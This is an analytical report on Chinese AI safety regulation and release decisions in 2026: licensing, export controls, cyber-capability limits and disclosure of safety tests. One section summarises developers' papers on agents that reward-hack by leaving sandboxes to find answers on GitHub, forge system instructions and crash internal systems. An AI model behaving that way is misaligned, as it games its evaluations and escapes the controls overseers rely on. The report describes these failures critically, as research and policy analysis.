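Zhang and Sheehan may also be describing different procedures. Bit Wise found a light algorithm registration alongside the heavier process for public-facing models. In February 2026, Beijing's officials counted 43 products that had completed "registration" separately from the 54 models they had helped with "filing". The lighter process is presumably for products built on models that have already been through the heavier one. But national authorities still reviewed the Mercedes-Benz assistant, even though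 it used a ByteDance model.

"Licence" seems the more accurate description for a developer opening its own chatbot to the mainland public in 2023 or 2024. It is less clear whether the term fits business products or companies filing in 2026. The question is hard to settle partly because so much of the published evidence comes through Sheehan, who wrote or co-wrote the Carnegie papers, commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article and supplied several of the Journal's main points about how the rules work. He is a careful observer with unusually good contacts, but his appearances in different publications don't count as separate confirmations.

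### How the contact changes a developer's own tests

A developer that doesn't know exactly what officials will ask has to find out from other people. The Hangzhou employee reported doing this through contacts at other companies, and the Journal reported that others pay agencies. Companies probably end up testing for similar things, since they draw on the same advice. The written standard and Beijing's guidance have probably reduced the guesswork since 2024.

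Chinese rules already require a self-assessment, but a company that may lose weeks by failing an official round also has reason to rehearse the test privately several times first. The question list that the Journal saw is consistent with this. However, no participant in these accounts describes a full internal rehearsal, so outsiders can only infer how often developers repeat the test and what score they aim for.

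Lawyers reported that companies retrain their models between official rounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives acceptable answers to 85% of sensitive questions. Its developer trains it on the company's own question bank until it scores 97% there, but it improves to only 89% on new questions. Officials then test it with their own new questions and tell the company it is not ready. The staff guess which subjects caused the trouble, add similar questions to the bank and train again. After a few rounds, the bank looks much like the officials' test, and the internal score predicts the official result quite well. That score may still be a poor guide to how the model answers questions that neither side has thought of. No source documents this effect in a Chinese filing, but it is a common risk whenever people train a model on the material they use to test it.

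A developer can also change the answers users see without changing the model. The Decoder reports that some companies built systems to replace problem answers as they appear, and that ByteDance was said to be a leader in this. Officials probably see the filtered answers too, so the company's engineers have a reason to test the filter and the model together. Testing them together is sensible preparation for a chatbot launch, but the engineers learn little about how the model would behave once someone had downloaded its weights.

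Official interest in political content may also draw effort away from dangerous-capability tests, because engineers respond to what the CAC cares about even when its rules are vague. After the CAC issued one such rule in 2022, about protecting workers from harsh algorithms, an engineering manager at a food delivery platform told Sheehan that changing its algorithm had become a top priority.

But Chinese developers also appear to work on other dangers without waiting for officials. One developer told Colville that the hardest part of training the company's agents was stopping them from hacking websites. The team had built its own safety framework, based partly on the work of METR, an American organisation that tests what AI models can do. Colville says that technicians had been working on agent safety for months before the CAC issued its opinions on the subject.

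Developers who neglect severe risks may do so for reasons other than political testing. Technicians at Moonshot told Colville that AI safety research was "overrated", and that the company had too little computing power to make research on superintelligent models worthwhile. In an April 2026 interview, AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, Sheehan suggested another reason: companies behind the leaders expect others to meet the most serious risks first. He was "pretty confident" that Chinese companies did much less sophisticated safety testing than OpenAI and Anthropic, though he also called their practice "quite opaque". Figures for the staff and computing time that a company devotes to each kind of test, before and after it files, would help distinguish between these explanations.

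Regulators learn from the contact as well. The Wall Street Journal described a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that by June 2026 officials understood the technology much better, because they had spent years designing tests with companies and reviewing the results. Some of what they learned went into the written rules. Officials and companies first worked out informally what counted as safe enough, and TC260's draft of October 2023 then set out specific tests. It is unclear whether the same officials could judge a test of hacking ability, since most of the reported contact has concerned content.

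### Speed, flexibility and fairness

Sheehan believes this way of working has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible", meaning that they issue narrow rules quickly, leave many details to technical standards and revise both as they learn. Officials who meet developers often can change a test soon after a new kind of model appears, while a legislature might take years. They can also ask an engineer why a model behaves as it does, which is hard to learn from a form.

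He was writing for Americans who feared that regulation would let China take the lead, and he points out that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones under much heavier rules. He gives more credit for this to researchers, capital and computing power, and does not claim that the rules caused it. The comparison is good evidence that strict pre-release checks needn't stop an industry from growing. It doesn't show whether private meetings work better than published procedures, because China has not tried publishing its procedures.

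The requirements have burdened some companies more than others. Sheehan reports that some waited several months for permission, while others moved from generative AI into industrial uses after seeing the requirements. A large company can afford the wait more easily than a start-up, and may have staff who helped write the standard. Average filing times also exclude companies that gave up.

Even Zhipu, a successful developer now called Z.AI, told investors in its Hong Kong listing documents that it could not guarantee regulators would always find it compliant, according to the New York Times report that Low reproduces. Such documents tend to include every conceivable risk, so the warning doesn't prove that regulators had treated Zhipu arbitrarily, but it is consistent with what the Hangzhou employee described. A company that gets no clear reason for failing has little to challenge, and its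 competitors can't check whether officials asked the same of everyone.

Beijing's one-on-one guidance may help with the delays and the guesswork, but it creates a conflict of interest. The officials who announced it also boasted that their city had more filed models than any other in China. If the same office coaches developers, recommends their models to the national authorities and counts each acceptance as a success, it has a reason to get the models accepted.

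## What release decisions in 2026 reveal

Releases are easier to verify than interview accounts, which depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Anyone can record when a company opened a model to customers, and whether and when it published the weights. In the second half of 2026, several Chinese developers delayed, weakened or closed their strongest models while the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) was preparing export controls on AI.

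There are at least four possible explanations: officials instructed the company, the company changed its plans because it expected a new rule, it wanted to sell access rather than give the weights away, or its staff judged the model too dangerous to publish as it stood. Several can be true of the same release, and a company has reason to stress safety in public whichever mattered most.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the information comes from |
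|---|---|---|
| By April | Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time | The release itself |
| June to early July | MOFCOM met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI | Three unnamed people, speaking to Reuters |
| 14 August | Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights | Z.AI |
| 25 August | Z.AI published the weights | The release itself |
| 16 October | MOFCOM proposed export controls and began export registration | Announcement 48 |
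| 22 October | DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration | A social media account linked to state television |
| 24 October | Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with reduced hacking ability | Moonshot |
| 4 November | Tencent released Hy4, trained without offensive cyber material | Tencent |
| By 17 November | Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without weights | The release itself |

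### The commerce ministry's meetings

Reuters reported the meetings on 7 July. MOFCOM led them, and officials from the NDRC, the planning agency, attended. Two of the three sources said participants discussed restrictions on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and that these restrictions might apply only to future models. Only one said officials talked about making the theft of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who could invest in start-ups. The two agencies and the three named companies did not respond to Reuters.

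The reported topics all concern who may obtain Chinese technology, and none is a test that developers should run before a release. Two sources did mention hacking, but they said officials worried that Washington might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, against China.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, called the report "not at all conclusive" in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* He suggested watching for closed releases from companies that previously published their best models, and for open-weight models with limits the government had required. By November, Moonshot and Tencent had put limits on new models, but nobody has shown that the government required them.

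The meetings did not immediately stop open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3, one of the largest Chinese models, around the time of the Reuters report. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, observed that both Kimi K3 and Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 had come out "seemingly without close scrutiny". He also wrote that developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators, and predicted that they would probably seek private approval before releasing a model with dangerous abilities. He is well informed, but he gives no example of a developer seeking such approval.

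### Z.AI's eleven-day delay

When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in a Reuters story in The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds.

Z.AI had some reason for caution. It built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. That training deliberately included practice at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even so, the company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

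GLM-5.3's published scores fit that description. CyberGym tests whether a model can produce inputs that trigger known flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a browser engine, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that Z.AI wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and also got one that was much better at exploiting them. These scores are Z.AI's own. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that the model had no entry on CyberGym's public leaderboard on 18 August.

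Z.AI delayed only the download of GLM-5.3's weights. Customers could use the model through the company's API and subscriptions from the start, although Z.AI reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The company said its protections included filters that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and someone who has the weights can remove those refusals by training the model again. Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the model.

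The extra days may have been more useful to software makers, who could fix flaws before attackers had their own copy of the model. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before it published the weights.

Z.AI published them on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze. In the model card, the company explains how it ran its benchmarks, down to the websites the model could reach during a test. It gives no results from the security assessment and doesn't say what the assessors tried or what finding would have stopped the release. The scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench are identical to those Z.AI gave at launch. So either the company did not change the abilities these benchmarks measure during the delay, or it changed the model and did not publish new scores.

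An instruction from MOFCOM seems unlikely to have caused the eleven-day delay. Z.AI attended the ministry's meetings, but officials who wanted to keep advanced models in China would have gained little from the delay, because anyone abroad could download the model afterward. Another agency might have wanted time to repair Chinese systems, though no source reports such a request. Expected export controls are an even weaker explanation, because a company that expected them would want to publish sooner.

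Commercial interest explains somewhat more. Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, and holding back the weights for security reasons advertised the model's capability. The licence also looks useful to Z.AI's business. According to noze, it requires any company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review, whose scope Z.AI decides, before selling access to the model. This condition could restrict a giant cloud provider but would not apply to a small criminal group. Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under a standard open licence without this condition.

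The warnings to software makers and the work with outside security partners are harder to explain as marketing. Most likely, Z.AI's staff were worried about misuse and the company also saw the publicity value of saying so. Outsiders can infer that Z.AI took the risk seriously enough to wait, but they learn little about how thorough the assessment was or whether a bad result would have changed the plan.

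### The vulnerability ledger

Z.AI also opened a public ledger of security flaws found with its models. When noze read it on 18 August, it had 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, and 1,097 of the findings were rated critical or high. Z.AI had disclosed 53. The other 2,383 were under embargo, the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the software's makers have had time to fix it.

An outsider could therefore examine about 2% of the findings and had to take the rest on trust. According to the ledger, one security company, Clouditera, submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%, and university laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai submitted another 537. As noze points out, these findings came from a programme with many human participants, so they are weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

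The ledger later disappeared from Z.AI's website, according to Colville, whose newsletter is the only source for this. Z.AI now says on the site that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even companies willing to disclose information need the government's permission.

Chinese law had restricted such disclosures long before GLM-5.3. Under rules that the CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2021, a product's maker must report a flaw to a government platform within two days of learning of it. People who discover flaws may not normally publish them before a fix is available, and they may not give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Z.AI had said that it listed only flaws already public, which would have complied with the ban on early publication. A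 count of embargoed findings without details presumably also reveals little to an attacker.

Officials may have ordered the removal, or Z.AI's lawyers may have decided that a private ledger was not worth the legal risk. A dated letter from a ministry would settle which explanation is right. Commercial interest is a poor explanation, since the ledger was free advertising for the model. Safety may have been a motive, but it would not explain why the company chose state databases in particular.

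Whatever the reason, the change makes Z.AI's claims harder to check. Unless the state databases record which AI model found each flaw, outsiders will not be able to count the ones GLM-5.3 found or see how many of them software makers confirmed.

### What Announcement 48 would control

Besides starting the export registration, Announcement 48 proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies could not export six of the 23 AI technologies among them and would need a licence for the other 17. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code, disguises it from detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that use AI to find software flaws would need a licence.

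A separate entry covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. It applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Chinese models that met it on 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | The amount of computing used in training | None, with the largest at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | The size of the model | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8 |
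| A place in the global top ten | Rankings of performance, specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency | Unclear, as the draft names no ranking body |

These counts come from ChinaTalk, which relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

The size test matters more in China than the computing test because of how Chinese companies build large models. Engineers often estimate the operations needed for training by multiplying six by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters that used all of them on every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 7 trillion tokens. Many Chinese developers instead use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. If the same model used only 95 billion parameters on each token, it would need about 175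 trillion tokens to reach the 10²⁶ limit, so probably only the size test would cover it.

The ranking test could apply to much smaller models, because a high rank in one specialised ability might be enough to qualify. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, but Z.AI claimed it had the best CyberGym score of any model it compared. A model could also qualify by ranking among the ten safest in the world.

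None of these three tests depends on how much harm a model could do. The entry on malicious code does depend on a model's abilities, so a developer would have to measure them to know whether the entry applied. Export law could therefore encourage dangerous-capability tests that the domestic launch rules don't require, but neither law firm mentions any duty to publish the results.

### Exemptions and interim registration

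The draft controls would not cover online access to a restricted model. They would also not cover technology that is already public, whether through an open release or an academic paper, a ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

This exemption would cover weights already published but not those a company plans to publish. The ministry promised automatic licensing for new open releases, which allows an export to go ahead once the company has registered it. Automatic licensing would presumably not help with a prohibited technology, because no licence can be issued for it. A developer that intends to publish its weights would then have a strong reason to keep the model out of the malicious-code entry.

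The draft also gives developers a reason to hurry. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a very large model could publish it before the rule becomes final, so that it is already public when the controls take effect.

The export registration will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case that MOFCOM specifies. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) warned companies in the middle of deals that the duty includes exports already under way. According to ChinaTalk, the registration is meant to give officials better information before they decide what to license, and no earlier revision of the catalogue included one like it.

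The comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the new prohibitions and licences as proposals, and the promised exemptions as not yet in force. Akin's article, posted on 20 November, calls both the list of technologies and the range of activities that require registration "unsettled". It describes the comment deadline as still to come, so Akin may have written it earlier.

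The only public sign of how registration works in practice is a 22 October post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, along with procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising overseas use. The Business Times called this an approval in its headline, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), but the passage it quotes describes completed procedures and mentions no safety decision, tests or specific models.

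If the claim is accurate, the two companies finished the process within six days. Officials could check a form in that time, but they could hardly examine a model's abilities unless they had started before the announcement. The post also suggests that publishing weights involves some official procedure, although MOFCOM has not publicly confirmed this. The post was meant to reassure companies that they could carry on as usual, so its author had reason to make the process sound quick and easy.

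According to the same post, government departments had been developing the revisions since the first half of the year and had consulted research institutions and companies. This supports the main point of the Reuters story, which relied on unnamed sources. It also means that some developers probably knew roughly what was coming months before the public did, which affects how to read every later release.

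### Moonshot and Tencent limit hacking ability

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft controls appeared, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and simulated practice tasks, but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

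The comparison version suggests that the filtering itself made a difference, but Moonshot ran the test and nobody else has verified the results. The weakened model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would advance the limits of cyber ability, a lower standard than making the model harmless.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept material on finding and repairing software flaws in the training data but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent said that its security specialists had found no sign of increased risk, and that the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. It promised to release the weights later, with a report on its safety tests. Unlike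 Moonshot, Tencent gave no score for a version trained without the data limits.

The announcement of 16 October probably did not cause the changes, although Ding and Anderson describe both releases as following the government's proposal and the dates fit. Training a model normally takes weeks or months, and the developer has to choose the training material first. Moonshot had eight days after the announcement and Tencent had nineteen. Both companies could have changed the later stages of training in that time, but filtering the main training text would have required an earlier decision.

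That leaves the serious possibility that companies anticipated the rules, since officials had been consulting the industry for months. This explanation fits Moonshot particularly well. K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class and would exceed the size limit, so Moonshot, which wanted to publish it openly, would benefit from automatic licensing. Removing hacking material would help keep the model out of the prohibited category. Moonshot also stood to benefit from the exemption for public technology because it planned to publish before the rules were final.

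Size was less of a concern for Tencent because Hy4's 770 billion parameters, reported in Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, are well under the limit. The entry on malicious code or a place in the top ten could still have mattered. But none of the prohibited AI technologies that Akin lists involves biology, so it is hard to explain Tencent's biological test as preparation for this rule.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, indicated the company's thinking more directly in November, when he said at an event in Hong Kong that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could do real harm. Yao used to work at OpenAI, which tests for both kinds of ability. His remark, the biological test and the choice of training material are together reasonable evidence that safety concerns inside Tencent influenced the release. The company also had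 reason to repair its reputation. In October it had disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, and researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service.

Both developers were also responding to the same public alarm. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A developer whose model appeared in a similar report could lose foreign customers, so both may have had a commercial reason to be cautious. The fact that two competitors made similar changes within two weeks is therefore poor evidence that an official told them to.

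Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. For open-weight models, this has an advantage over filters because the person who downloads the model can't simply undo the removal.

### Alibaba keeps its best models closed

Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship, but this may not have been a response to the draft controls. Although Alibaba attended the ministry's meetings and released the model about a month after Announcement 48, it had already kept its best model closed by April, before the meetings that Reuters described. Webster noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI kept publishing theirs, which suggested to him that Alibaba had made a business decision.

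Withholding a model's weights makes business sense because a rival can host an open-weight model and undercut the company that paid to train it. Training is also getting more expensive. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, several times larger than most current ones, according to The Straits Times.

Models of that size would far exceed the proposed limit, so export controls would give Alibaba another reason to keep the weights in China. It could still sell access abroad, because online services would be exempt. Alibaba began withholding weights for commercial reasons but may continue partly because of regulation, with no visible change in what it releases.

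The other explanations have less support. Ding and Anderson quote no safety reason from Alibaba for withholding the weights, although they report that its recent models also have reduced offensive abilities. If a dangerous test result had decided the matter, Alibaba might have mentioned it, as Z.AI did in August. An instruction to withhold the weights is also possible, but Alibaba was already doing so.

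### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Dated plans would be the most useful evidence. If Moonshot's engineers had decided to filter cyber material in the spring, before the company heard anything about export rules, safety or business reasons would be more likely. If the decision followed a meeting with officials and the minutes mentioned filtering, the company would more likely have been anticipating rules or following an instruction. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the officials only warned that rules were coming, which would leave the choice to the company, or asked it to remove certain abilities.

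Companies are unlikely to publish such records, but their later behaviour will provide some evidence. Moonshot trained, or at least tested, a version of K3.1 Pro without the cyber limits. Online access would be exempt from the controls for large models, so the company might be able to sell that version as a service and publish only the weaker one. Doing so would suggest that it was concerned about open weights or export law, while keeping the stronger version from all customers would make a general worry about misuse more plausible.

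The final catalogue will also help show whether export rules explain why Alibaba keeps its flagship closed. If the catalogue confirms automatic licensing for open-weight models and Alibaba still doesn't release the weights, export rules would be a weak explanation and profit a stronger one. If Alibaba publishes the weights as soon as licensing becomes easy, the rules were probably holding it back. Similarly, if the final version drops the malicious-code entry, a company that removed offensive hacking material from its training data only to satisfy the export rules could be expected to restore it.

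The case for a company's own safety judgement would be much stronger if the company announced in advance which test result would delay or change a release, and then published the result. Z.AI announced a release date for its weights but no such test criterion, and it released them before that date. Outsiders could learn more if a company postponed a release a second time because the model had failed a test.

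## What Chinese developers publish about their safety tests

Z.AI has not published the results of its security assessment of GLM-5.3, which is normal among Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a California firm, reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

The nine companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The count, published in October 2026, runs to 15 September. It covers 741 product models and 116 research models, according to the Arabic news site Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). For each release, the researchers recorded the date, the licence and whether the weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

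A release counted only if the company had published a figure or a substantive finding about that model. The finding could concern harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A general claim that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count, according to the Reuters story in The Indian Express.

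| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Neither a result nor complete silence | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Reuters gives the totals of 31 and 813 but doesn't explain the 13 releases in between. Their documents may have mentioned safety too vaguely to count, or given a result that the researchers couldn't match to one model. Even if all 13 had proper results, the share would rise only to 5.1%.

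Although all 31 results are the companies' own claims, the nine available by launch are the most useful evidence of pre-release testing, since a company can't publish a genuine result before running the test. The other 22 may come from tests run only after the public had started using the model.

The 3.6% also depends on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. Suppose one company launches a single model and publishes a test for it, while another launches ten sizes of a model and publishes the same test for only the largest. The first would score 100% and the second 10%, although both published results for their best model. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety because companies name their sizes and versions differently.

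The figure also includes old models, because the count starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before China required chatbot testing. It is therefore a poor guide to what companies publish about their flagship models today.

According to a count by SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model (one of the most capable of its time) with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A company that published tests for only one or two of these risks would not meet that standard. Z.AI, for instance, published two cyber scores for GLM-5.3, but presented them partly as achievements. A count like this one needs a rule for how to treat scores that both promote a model and indicate its risks. The count ended before Moonshot published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its cyber limits, and before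 Tencent published a brief statement about Hy4 and biological experiments.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. Several of them publish system cards for major models, but the same method would also count their minor versions, so their share might be well below 100%. SemiAnalysis also warned that finding no result in the documents it checked does not prove that nobody ran a test.

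### What the graders could see

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to judge the companies' safety practices more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers to grade nine companies, three of them Chinese, on 37 indicators in six areas. On a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), Anthropic came first with a C+.

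| | Z.AI | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- |
| Answered the survey | Yes | No | No |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to pre-release testing. It covers dangerous-capability tests, how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, trials of whether people can do more harm with the model's help, and outside testing before release. The institute says it looks for assessments that companies have carried out, not ones they have only promised, but reviewers can't credit tests they don't know about.

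The current harms grade depends much less on what a company discloses, because several of its indicators are benchmarks that outsiders can run on a released model. All three Chinese companies got better grades on current harms than on risk assessment. This could be because they run more tests than they report, or because they train their models to behave acceptably in conversation but do little testing for severe risks.

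Z.AI's F is slightly stronger evidence than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's because Z.AI answered the survey, which included six questions about external safety testing before deployment. It could therefore have described work it had not published. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer, which directly lowered their marks because answering the survey is one of the information-sharing indicators.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect GLM-5.3 or any of the autumn's releases. The index also leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot.

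The Future of Life Institute's safety index may suit American companies better than Chinese ones. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that it scored companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China's regulations made self-governance less necessary. But the 2026 edition calls on all three Chinese companies to publish a full safety framework and describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" on the most severe risks. A company may reasonably run only the content tests the law requires, but Chinese launch rules don't require dangerous-capability tests, so deferring to them leaves those risks uncovered.

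The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores how transparent the company is. It awards one point or none on each indicator and prints the evidence beside the score. The first 15 indicators concern training data. DeepSeek earned points on four of them, for explaining where its model-generated training data came from, why it used that data, and how and why it filtered its data in general. It earned no points on the other 11, which include its largest public datasets and the pay of the people who wrote and labelled data.

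The evidence comes from DeepSeek's papers, policies and code pages, and many entries record that the company provided no information. This suggests that the researchers compiled the report without DeepSeek's help. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* is similar, and its first answer comes from the technical report on Qwen 3. A low score in a report compiled this way reflects how much researchers could find, and the company might have been able to answer more questions.

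DeepSeek says that it screens out hate speech, pornography and violence and tests its data before training. Stanford gave it a point for describing this process but none for explaining how the process is carried out. If DeepSeek follows the Chinese launch standard, it has figures for how much of its training data was acceptable that the public has not seen.

DeepSeek makes similarly general statements about its models. According to Arab48, the company says in a public document on how it trains them that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. This statement doesn't specify which model DeepSeek tested or what it found, so SemiAnalysis's method would exclude it.

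DeepSeek has also published at least one unfavorable result. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that its model had a jailbreak rate up to three times higher than those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem, but such a system would protect only the version DeepSeek hosts.

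### What technical papers admit about agents

Technical papers also describe failures that companies noticed while building their models. Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read the papers that Chinese companies had published in 2026, looking for accounts of agents misbehaving.

He found that they were all struggling with reward hacking, which happens when a model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. An agent that can use a computer has many more ways to cheat. For example, when it is tested on repairing software, it may search the internet for a finished repair.

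DeepSeek, Z.AI and Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops models, all reported that their agents used network connections available inside the sandbox to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached GitHub even though the company had blocked other routes. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

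MiniMax disclosed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training chatbots to seem realistic, but neither it nor Moonshot said whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August, in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may have seen this behaviour and left it out of its paper, or the model may never have had the opportunity in Moonshot's own sandboxes.

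In September, Alibaba's AI group tested Qwen3.8 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI. Its published results show that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to look for answers. Alibaba had an interest in finding a competitor's model worse than its own, but it also reported that Qwen3.8 made such attempts. It did not measure how many attempts succeeded.

These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the companies. They also show that staff were monitoring the agents closely enough to notice, for example, that one had reached GitHub. But noticing a failure during training doesn't show that the developer tested the finished model before release. A developer might see an agent cheat, repair the sandbox and never check whether the released model still tries to cheat. Most of the admissions also lack rates, so "sometimes" could mean one training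 run in three or one in three hundred.

A company may report reward hacking for reasons that have little to do with safety. A model that gets rewards for cheating doesn't learn the task, which ruins training, so other engineers want to know how to prevent it. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June that reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of continued training towards an imperfect goal. Engineers have less professional interest in publishing how well a model could help with a biological weapon. Technical papers are therefore likely to give better coverage to failures that slow down engineers than to dangers that affect only outsiders.

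Colville says that none of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in another organisation's systems, and that no third-party evaluator had produced evidence of such a case. That is mildly reassuring, but few outsiders could find one.

### Incidents that only officials hear about

Measures that China adopted in 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville writes that the measures don't require them to tell the public, and that American companies have no comprehensive federal duty to do so either. A Chinese developer whose AI agent broke into another company's network could therefore comply with the measures without telling the public.

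The public often learns of an incident from the victim. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI published its account. Colville thinks victims are a less reliable source in China, where they would also report to the authorities. Employees are another possible source, but he notes that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.AI and Alibaba to adopt one.

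Chinese companies can still choose to disclose safety problems, as Tencent did in October when it reported that its testing agents had browsed the web in unintended ways. It is less clear whether they would be free to do so after a grave incident. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* discusses the possibility that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with Covid-19. Colville similarly points to the decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping. Both base their predictions on past disasters of other kinds, and no known AI incident in China has been serious enough to test them.

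### How much silence tells an outsider

How far a lack of published results should change an outsider's mind depends on how often companies publish when they do test.

When developers publish few of their test results, the lack of a published result is only weak evidence that a model was not tested. Suppose developers tested 100 of 200 models and published results for 10 of those 100. Before looking for published results, an outsider would give any one model a 50% chance of having been tested. Of the 190 models with no published result, 90 were tested, so finding no result lowers that chance only to about 47%.

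If developers publish results for 90 of the 100 models they tested, 110 models have no published results. Developers tested only 10 of those 110, so the chance that a model without published results was tested falls to about 9%.

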